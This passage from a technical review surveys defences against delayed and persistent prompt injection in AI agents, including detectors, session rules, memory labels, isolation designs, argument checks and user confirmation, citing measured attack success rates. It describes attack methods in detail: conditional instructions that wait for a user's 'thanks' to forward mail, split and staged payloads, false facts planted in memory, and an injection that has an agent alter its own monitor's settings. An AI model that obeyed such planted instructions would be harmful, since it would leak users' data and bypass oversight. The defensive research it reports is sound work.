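| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.013% |

The 2% is a fitted value. If false alarms cluster in overlapping windows, the true rate per window is higher, but the rate per document still grows with length as the formula predicts.

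Adjusting the threshold for document length solves most of this problem, at least for the injections in the test. When the threshold for each length was set to just avoid flagging any of the 500 harmless documents of that length, DeFuse still caught between 95.4% and 99.8% of the injected ones. A single threshold for all lengths works much worse. One such threshold flagged about 5% of harmless emails from the Enron archive. Applied unchanged to full-length documents from other sources, it flagged 17.7% of ordinary web pages, 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of US government reports, which are typically about 6,700 words long.

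Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to length alone, which is plausible for the reports. Length doesn't obviously explain the web pages, which have three times the false-positive rate of the Enron emails but a similar median length (212 words against 200). A few very long pages could explain some of the gap, but the web pages also had a higher rate when the researchers cut every document to 100 words (6.3% against 3.6%), so some of it comes from the kind of text.

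### Wording the detector has not met

A detector could learn the generator's phrases and miss the same idea in other words. To test for this, Szczepaniak and colleagues split the generator's sentence patterns, opening phrases, condition words, triggers and payloads, using 70% of each for training and 30% for testing. They repeated this with ten different splits and put the unseen injections into 100-word emails. DeFuse caught 88.0% of them on average while flagging 4.7% of harmless emails. The result varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With no false alarms allowed, DeFuse caught only about a third on average, a figure the researchers call unreliable because it varied so much.

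So the detector learned more than a list of phrases, but the test was fairly easy because the unseen injections came from the same generator and pursued the same kinds of goal as the training examples. When the researchers tested other detectors on kinds of goal left out of training, the ranking of the methods reversed. The range of possible triggers is also much wider than any list of phrases. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, instructions that waited for two harmless cues to occur together succeeded in 78% and 72% of cases on the two models tested.

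Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection, a limitation they acknowledge. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how much testing against a fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence's strength. Attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found success rates near zero. There is also some reason to doubt DeFuse's design, because it scores 15 words at a time and so can't connect a condition with an action several sentences later.

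### A language model as the entry check

A language model that judges the incoming text might depend less on particular phrases. None of the three released detectors works this way. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compared several detectors on 250 indirect injections from a public benchmark, all written without delay in mind. The comparison includes Aegis, an agent memory system made by Karunanidhi's company. Aegis checks each new memory with fixed rules and can then pass it to a language model. The table gives percentages. The harmless sentences with suspicious words come from a set designed to provoke false alarms.

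| Check | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences with suspicious words flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 66.0 | 42.8 | 3.9 |
| Aegis, rules only | 62.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Aegis, rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 93.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

The 83.2% and the 1.5% false-positive rate come from different configurations of Aegis, although the study's abstract pairs them. With the language model switched on, Aegis flagged 3.5% of the tricky harmless sentences. The rules' 62.0% came from a filter for passwords and keys, which reacted to strings in the injections that looked like credentials. The rules written to recognise injections caught none of these attacks.

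Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own did best. Chang and colleagues ran a small test of the same approach on conditional injections. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo and had a model rewrite each attack so that it was conditional, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed only the content of the agent's work, such as an amount or a recipient. Without a defence, none of the original attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna, but seven of the rewritten ones did. A DeBERTa classifier reduced this to three, as did PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions.

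The difference between seven successes and three is too small to show that either check works. The rewriting also changed three properties at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. The effect on users is clearer. The agent still finished 90% of their tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the classifier. Removing one suspicious sentence can leave the rest of a document usable, while blocking the whole document takes away what the user asked for. But having a language model read every document is slower and more expensive than running DeFuse, and the checking model reads text that an attacker wrote.

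### A false statement with nothing to detect

Karunanidhi then tested Aegis on false statements. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in the planted memory the assistant says there are 15. The exchanges contain no instruction, trigger or unusual wording, and Karunanidhi did not refine them against the system. They made up 1.2% of the stored memories. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The screening, which catches 83.2% of indirect injections, blocked none of the 360 exchanges.

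Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind would not have helped, since the only thing wrong with such a sentence is that it is false. To detect that, the check would need another source for the fact, and if it had one, the assistant would have little need for the memory.

This is convincing for a check that examines only the text. A check that could also search existing memories would detect that 15 contradicts 20, but a contradiction may be a genuine update, because people's circumstances change. In the full benchmark from which Karunanidhi drew the questions, 78 of 500 test whether the memory is updated after such changes, and a check that rejected every contradiction would get those wrong.

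The argument applies to the corrupted facts described earlier, except that a check can still look for any prompt injection the attacker uses to plant them.

### What each form shows when it arrives

The four forms of attack in the table leave an entry check with very different evidence.

| Form | Visible at entry | Not visible at entry | What an entry check can do in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
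| Conditional instruction | The action, the trigger and the condition | Whether the trigger will occur, and what the user will want by then | Recognise an instruction to the agent, and also flag some legitimate ones |
| Staged payload | A link or a request to search | The harmful text, which may not exist yet | Catch the later text, if the check covers every tool result |
| Split payload | One fragment or several, perhaps with the cue | The other fragments and what they mean together | Recognise the cue, or catch the whole if the check examines all the pieces together |
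| Corrupted fact | A false statement | The truth | Nothing, without another source for the fact |

A check on incoming content can still catch part of a staged payload. As the earlier calculation showed, staging gains the attacker little if the same detector inspects every tool result. Blocking the opening text isn't practical, since most web pages contain links.

Whether a check can catch a split payload depends on how much text it examines at once. DeFuse never has two fragments in the same window if thousands of words of filler separate them. Chang and colleagues conclude that a defender may have to link information across sources and keep it over several interactions. A language model that received the whole context each time something new arrived would have all the pieces, but it would also have to recognise what they mean together. The cue is still the part a check is most likely to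 catch, but it needn't contain a condition, so a detector trained on conditional wording may miss it.

The conditional instruction is the only form that is complete on arrival, so training a detector should help most with it. But some legitimate conditional instructions are meant for the agent, such as a README that tells a coding agent which command to run when a test fails. These are grammatically similar to the attack and differ in whether the writer has the authority to give the instruction. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured false alarms on emails, encyclopaedia articles, web pages, government reports, chat datasets and simulated tool results. None of these sets consists of instructions that an agent is supposed to follow, so the low false-positive rates may not hold for coding agents, even though eight of the nine products in their trials were coding agents.

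## Which defences work after the content has entered?

An entry check can judge only the incoming text. When the user says "thanks", a defence can also use the user's message, the agent's proposed tool call and any record of where the agent's instructions came from. The table shows the four moments at which such a defence can act in the "thanks" email example.

| When the defence acts | What it does | Effect on the "thanks" email |
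|---|---|---|
| While untrusted content is in the context | Suspends tools that send, write or run code | Stops the forwarding, along with everything else the user wants to send |
| When the agent writes to memory | Inspects or labels what the agent is about to save | None, unless the agent saves the sentence |
| When the agent reads memory back | Treats saved text according to its source | None in the same session |
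| When a tool is about to run | Compares the call with what the user asked for | Stops the forwarding, because "thanks" doesn't ask for it |

The plain email attack doesn't use memory, so the two memory checks don't affect it. They matter if the attack also gets the assistant to save the email's rule as a note, because "thanks" could then trigger the rule in any later session.

### One turn or the whole session

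Let untrusted content enter the context at turn *i*. At turn *t*, two rules for the privileged tools are possible:

- The turn rule, which was Google's original limit on Gemini, blocks them if *t* = *i*.
- The session rule blocks them if *t* ≥ *i*, until the session ends.

The email arrives in turn 1 and the trigger in turn 2, so only the session rule stops the forwarding.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that can enforce either rule by allowing calls only to tools in a current set. Reading untrusted content removes a fixed group of tools from the set, and a trusted input can add some. In the paper's example, a summariser starts with an inbox tool and a web-fetching tool. A fetch injected through an email succeeds unless reading the email removes the fetch tool, in which case the monitor denies the call regardless of the model's output. Whether the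 monitor enforces the turn rule or the session rule depends on which tools the user's next message restores. If "thanks" counts as a trusted input that returns the tools, the attack works.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) covers monitors that restore an agent's tools when it receives a trusted input or starts a fresh session. In one case in the paper, an injection in a source file gets the agent to change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise deny. The monitor therefore has to protect its own settings too.

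To lift the session rule safely, the framework would have to delete from the context both the email and everything the model wrote from turn *i* onwards, because the model wrote those messages after reading the email and may have repeated its instruction in them. In Rehberger's 2024 demonstration, the planted text made Gemini repeat the instruction in its own reply.

The session rule blocks privileged tools far more often than the turn rule. For illustration, if each turn has an independent 20% chance of bringing in untrusted content, the turn rule blocks privileged tools in 20% of turns. Under the session rule, the chance of a block at turn *t* is 1 − 0.8^*t*, which reaches 89% at turn 10 and averages 64% over the first ten turns.

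Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that permissions should last as long as the user's current task, not the session. Their system, IntentCap, uses a language model to draft short-lived permissions from the user's request and other sources, including tool results, skills and memory. A fixed program checks the permissions before any action with side effects. They report that IntentCap blocked the violations they tested and rejected no harmless actions.

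"Thanks" sets no task, so it shouldn't produce permission to forward mail, while "send the signed contract to accounts" should. Most users would probably want this rule. But to apply it, a model has to work out what the user meant, and planted text can influence its interpretation, as SafeBreach's attack on Gemini's later safeguard showed.

### Labels that last beyond the session

The session rule ends with the session, but a saved note doesn't. To cover memory, the framework can give each stored item a label of origin. It labels an item untrusted if the agent wrote it at any turn *t* ≥ *i*, while the session rule was in force. When the agent retrieves an untrusted item in a later session, at turn *r*, the framework treats it as untrusted content arriving at that turn. In that session, the framework blocks privileged tools if

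*t* ≥ min(*i*, *r*)

where *i* is now the first turn of the new session in which fresh untrusted content arrives.

In the earlier invoice example, retrieving the saved address would block the sending tool in the same turn. The attacker wouldn't get a copy of the invoice, but the user couldn't send it either. If one stored item in ten came from an untrusted source and the framework loaded ten items at random into each session, about 65% of sessions would start with the tools blocked (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

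*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, rejects session-wide labels because one web excerpt would make everything from a session untrusted. Such labels never miss a dangerous item, but they make most of the memory inaccessible, so the paper calls them sound but "unusable". AgentKernel instead works out which pieces of source text support each memory and labels the memory accordingly. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between these pieces, so that a memory gets a more trusted label than it should. The design leaves this risk in place and relies on a separate list of permitted actions, which the operating system enforces whatever the labels are.

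### Where planted text gets through

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured which of these moments matter for different models. They put a unique string, a canary, in each planted payload and logged whether it appeared in a tool result, in a memory the agent wrote, in the context of a second agent that read the memory, and in an outgoing tool call. They ran 950 trials on five models in March and April 2026. The payloads gave plain orders without a trigger, so the trials tested whether an injection survives in memory, not whether it can wait for a trigger.

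In the main relay test, one agent summarised a poisoned web page into shared memory, and another agent read the summary and sent a report. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3, the canary reached memory every time and then the outgoing report. With GPT-5-mini, it reached memory in 3 of 20 runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never reached memory in 40 runs. Every model had read the payload, so the outcome depended on what each model wrote in its summary.

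Wang and Zhang suggest that Claude filters what it writes to memory but not what it reads from it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the attack in two of three runs when a different model had written the memory. But in another of their tests, the Claude models read a payload loaded into memory before the session began and never obeyed it. A much larger study by Pulipaka and colleagues supports the pattern better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory but often acted on one already in its context.

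The canary also shows only whether a string survived, and a summary could drop the string but keep the instruction in other words. Wang and Zhang describe Claude's summaries as clean, but for other models a missing canary is weaker evidence that the instruction is gone.

Wang and Zhang also tested a filter that scanned each memory write for suspicious keywords. It stopped every attack that came through a PDF. In the text tests, which were run in groups of eight, every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek still succeeded. Wang and Zhang explain that the payload was sometimes in memory before the session started, so the filter never inspected it. That can't explain the relay test, in which the agent wrote the payload during the session. The filter might have missed that payload because it was worded without the keywords the filter recognises.

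### Checks on what the agent saves

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li and colleagues tested three defences against their sleeper attacks. The first added instructions about reliability to the agent's prompt. The second used a guard model, LlamaGuard, to read tool results and mark unsafe content as untrusted. The third, which they call runtime defence, used a monitoring model to read tool results and check every proposed write to memory or skills, blocking writes it judged unsafe. Each model faced 450 attacks, 50 for each combination of strategy and kind of state. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

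| Defence | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 14.7 | 42.4 | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Added instructions | 34.2 | 13.3 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Guard model | 30.7 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Checks on results and writes | 22.2 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 15.1 | 16.4 |

The effect of added instructions depended heavily on the model. They more than halved the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1, but on Qwen3.5-Plus they stopped only 12 of the 166 attacks that had succeeded without them, which could be chance. The guard model's lead on Qwen3.5-Flash was seven attacks out of 450, which could also be chance.

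Even the best defence only roughly halved the number of successful attacks, probably in part because of what it inspects. Text in the conversation history persists without a write, so a third of the attacks had to get past only the check on tool results. Another third, partly overlapping with the first, planted corrupted facts, such as a false product number, which contain nothing that a monitor would recognise as unsafe. As Li and colleagues describe it, the runtime defence also doesn't examine the harmful call, so an attack that survives planting meets little further resistance.

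The rates may also understate how many planted instructions remain. In the undefended benchmark, 51.8% of the runs that tried to plant a dormant instruction in memory ended with an attempt to save it but no attack in that session. Li and colleagues showed that many such instructions worked in a new session. A defence that makes the agent less likely to act on the trigger, but doesn't block the write to memory, would score well in this comparison and leave the instruction in place.

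*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for the write itself. Its benchmark, ClawTrojan, has 339 attacks on a simulated version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with local files. In one example, which combines persistence and splitting, a project note states that release reports need a short diagnostic block, and a configuration file later defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the notes into a shared document.

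Their defence, DASGuard, handles a proposed file write in these steps:

1. The framework applies the edit to a temporary copy of the file.
2. A detector scans the changed passages for text that could control the agent. It uses fixed rules, similarity to known examples and overlap with passages it flagged earlier.
3. DASGuard traces each suspicious passage to its source and checks whether the user or the operator clearly authorised it.
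4. It removes unauthorised control text, or rewrites it as a quoted or unverified claim, and commits the cleaned copy.

It blocks suspicious external actions, such as sending a message, because nothing can repair them afterwards.

With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 95.5% of attack steps without a defence and 15.8% with DASGuard. The share of attacks in which every step succeeded fell from 89.1% to 5.9%. This protection depends almost entirely on knowing where text came from. When Tan and colleagues removed the source labels, the success rate per step rose to 92.7%, while removing DASGuard's record of earlier findings raised it only to 20.1%.

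Tan and colleagues tested each attack on GPT-5.4 while building the benchmark and repaired those that failed, so the 95.5% is not an estimate of how vulnerable GPT-5.4 is in general. GPT-5.4 also judged the results. The comparison between defences is still informative, though the researchers left attackers who adapt to DASGuard for future work.

DASGuard's false-alarm rate is harder to judge because the test included only 92 harmless steps. It wrongly interfered with 12 of them, or 13.0%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. DASGuard also treats a file in the workspace as clean unless it overlaps with something the detector has already flagged, so a planted passage that the detector misses once is labelled clean the next time the agent reads it. Labelling the file by its origin, whether or not the detector reacted, would prevent this but would bring back more of the drawbacks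 of session-wide labels.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The session rule removes the model's tools but leaves the attacker's text in its context, whereas isolation removes only the text.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to every tool call. The main agent starts a worker agent to read the raw result in a separate context. The worker returns only data in a predefined format, which an ordinary program checks before the main agent receives the data. For the email example, the worker might return a list of senders, dates and short summaries. A validator and a sanitiser add further checks on calls that change something.

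With isolation and the added checks, the attack success rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on another benchmark, ASB. Isolation without the checks gave 2.19%. The defended agents completed 64.36% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% for undefended agents, because the main agent had less clutter in its context. According to Tan and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, neither benchmark includes a conversation of several turns with the user, so the results don't show whether the defence stops an injection that waits for a later user message, such as "thanks".

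The format check controls only the shape of the data, so a summary field can contain any sentence, including one that tells the assistant what to do if the user says "thanks". If the worker may return only "urgent", "routine" or "spam", the attacker can at most make it return the wrong word, but a user who wants to know what the email is about still needs a summary.

Wen and colleagues also measured how an injection's position affects undefended agents. In tasks with four rounds of tool calls, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. They conclude that text which stays in the context gets more chances to work. Some of this decline may come from how they grouped the runs. If they counted the rounds in the attacked runs, an agent that obeyed an injection in the fourth round would have made another call, and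 its run would no longer have counted as having four rounds.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), follows the dual-LLM pattern. One model plans from the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content, has no tools and only answers the planner's questions. CaMeL also tracks the data each value came from and checks that origin against policies. In the "thanks" example, only the quarantined model reads the attacker's sentence, so no instruction should be left waiting for the user's closing word.

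That holds only if the separation carries over to the next turn. Suppose the quarantined model's summary repeats the attacker's sentence, and the assistant shows the summary to the user. If the framework then gives the planner the whole conversation, the planner reads the attacker's sentence as a reply from the assistant, as Gemini did in 2024.

Tan and colleagues tested an adapted version of CaMeL on ClawTrojan. It reduced the step success rate from 95.5% to 74.3%, more than any other existing defence they tried, but private data still leaked in 90.2% of the steps designed to disclose it. They found that many attacks still succeeded in at least one step once planted text in local files took effect. If an agent trusts its own workspace, an attacker can use files there to bypass CaMeL's quarantine. The original design might do better than the adaptation.

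How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends on the task. In Tan and colleagues' tests on harmless tasks, 94.6% were completed with CaMeL, compared with 98.9% without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that cooperating agents completed substantially fewer tasks when each ran CaMeL separately. Extending the protection to messages between agents reduced completion only slightly further.

Information-flow control is the general form of such tracking. Every piece of data carries a label, anything computed from the data inherits it, and the system blocks low-trust data from steering a high-trust action. *SPA* (2026) applies this to agents that handle several queries in a row and plan before reading outside data. In the single-query AgentDojo tests, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the labels and none with them, but the share of completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. A check stopped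 about 53% of the runs, typically because the plan needed to pass untrusted tool output as an argument to a more trusted tool, as when an agent copies the amount from a bill to pay it.

On a multi-query version of AgentDojo, SPA's labels also kept attack success near zero, but the agent again completed fewer tasks. Among evaluations of the isolation and information-flow designs, this comes closest to testing delay, though answering several queries isn't the same as encountering a planted trigger.

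Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, similarly write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that fixed policies of this kind can provably block unsafe actions but currently appear to have significant drawbacks.

| Defence | Attack success, undefended → defended | Harmless tasks completed, undefended → defended | Tested on delayed attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
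| AgentSys | 0.78% on AgentDojo with the defence | 63.54% → 64.36% | No |
| CaMeL, adapted by Tan and colleagues | 95.5% → 74.3% of steps | 98.9% → 94.6% | Yes, planted in files |
| SPA, adding labels to its planner | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% | Several queries in a row |
| Checks on results and writes | 31.8% → 16.4% | Not part of the comparison | Yes |
| DASGuard | 95.5% → 15.8% of steps | 98.9% → 87.0% | Yes, planted in files |

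The low attack success rates come from tests in which the attack acts at once or the model already resisted nearly every attack. The tests with planted content started from much higher rates, and more attacks still succeeded with the defences in place. This is partly because Tan and colleagues selected attacks that worked, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

### Checking where each argument came from

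A check just before a tool runs is the last chance to stop an attack, and there may be no sign of the attack before then. Wang and Zhang measured how far GPT-4o-mini's actions strayed from its task at each step. When the payload was in memory, attacked runs looked like clean ones until the harmful call.

The simplest defence checks whether the user's request calls for the tool the agent is about to use. It would stop the "thanks" email, since the user didn't ask the agent to send any email. It cannot detect a corrupted fact. In the earlier online-shop example, the agent calls the tool the user asked for, but with a product number that the attacker planted. To catch this, the defence has to check where the number came from and whether that source is allowed to choose which product to delete.

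*APEX* (2026) shows how such a check works on a case from AgentDojo. The user asks the agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The file contains a notice of a €100 increase and an attacker's instruction to change the recipient of a recurring payment. Before acting, APEX writes a contract from the user's request. The contract takes the current amount, the recipient and the other details from the existing scheduled payment in the bank's records. It takes only the increase from the file. Even if the agent tries to follow the attacker's instruction, the contract rejects an account number from the file.

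Unlike a blanket ban on untrusted arguments, this contract lets the task finish. The remaining risk is the one number the file may supply. If the attacker changed €100 to €1,000, the contract would not block the change. For the online shop, a contract could take the product number from the shop's own catalogue instead of the agent's memory, if the user named the product.

Fixed limits on tool-call arguments also leave gaps. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* examines a monitor that permits payments only to approved payees. The monitor stops the benchmark's attack, a payment to an outside account, but not an injection that makes the agent pay an approved biller twice.

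Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, treat the problem as one of reachability, meaning which content has a path of influence to a given call. Their system checks each call immediately before it runs, trying to cut paths from untrusted content and comparing the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request permits. In 1,167 paired cases, most of the security gain came from comparing effects. The tested version could also restore an authorised call that the path check had proposed to block. This limits needless refusals, but the results therefore describe a looser configuration than the one the formal guarantee covers.

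Wen and colleagues group AgentArmor with systems that check each step of an agent's recorded actions against privilege rules. They note that validating a whole record takes more computation as the interaction grows. Delay makes this worse, because the check at the trigger turn has to cover everything since the planted text arrived.

Tracking is easier after an attack than before one. Wang and Zhang matched the words in outgoing tool calls against earlier tool results and stored memories, and correctly reconstructed the attacker's path in all 22 compromised runs they examined. This is useful to an investigator, but because every run was an attack, the results don't show how many legitimate calls the method would also implicate. A model that paraphrased the payload might also leave no matching words.

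Even a perfect check on authority can't stop an agent from misusing what the user has allowed. *L3M* (2026) describes this limit in a framework where the authority for a call comes from a token the model can't forge. A file that says the agent may publish code can lead the model to try, but the attempt fails without the right token. However, an agent that may both read a secret key and publish to some location can copy the key there. L3M also strips credentials from tool output and marks that output as untrusted, but the paper doesn't claim that either step provides security.

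### Asking the user

When a framework can't determine what the user wanted, it can ask them, as Gemini does before some actions. Tan and colleagues suggest sending DASGuard's uncertain cases to the user, which they consider a small burden.

Closing remarks such as "thanks" are the most effective triggers, but confirmation can still work against them, even though the user has stopped paying attention. The agent has to show the proposed call, for example forwarding twelve messages to an unfamiliar address, and wait for a separate approval. The request is then conspicuous because the user has asked for nothing, and if the user has already left, nobody approves it. For this to work, the system must treat silence as a refusal and never carry an approval over from an earlier message.

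Confirmation fails when the system takes an ordinary reply as approval. SafeBreach's attack on the Gemini voice assistant exploited this by attaching a hidden question to a harmless one. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needs even less from the user. A document about Albert Einstein makes Copilot finish the requested summary and then ask whether the information was helpful. The question doesn't mention saving anything, but either a positive or a negative answer meets the planted condition, and Copilot stores a malicious instruction in its memory. The instruction affects later conversations, including replies that contain the user's secrets.

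The agent can also collect what an attack needs by asking the user questions. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, agents using the strategy that questions the user first obtained every required detail in 50.9% of runs. When they did, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. The simulated user was cooperative, and real users might reveal less. But people expect assistants to ask for details, so they may see a request for an account number as routine.

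Asking for confirmation too often is a separate problem. If a framework asks wherever the session rule would have blocked a tool, users in the earlier illustration would see a request in about six of the first ten turns, assuming that the agent needs a privileged tool in each. Under the turn rule, they would see two. Users who approve six ordinary requests in a row have little reason to study the seventh. L3M assigns each tool to a tier so that people review the actions that matter most. This only helps if the attacker needs one of those actions, and a single email can be enough to leak a file.

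Corrupted facts are the hardest case for confirmation, because the user did ask for the action. A confirmation prompt that asks whether to delete product 48213 looks right to someone who has just asked for a deletion and doesn't remember the number. The framework would do better to look up the number in the shop's catalogue and show the product's name. If it labels data with its origin, it could add that the number came from a web page the agent read last week, which might make the user stop.
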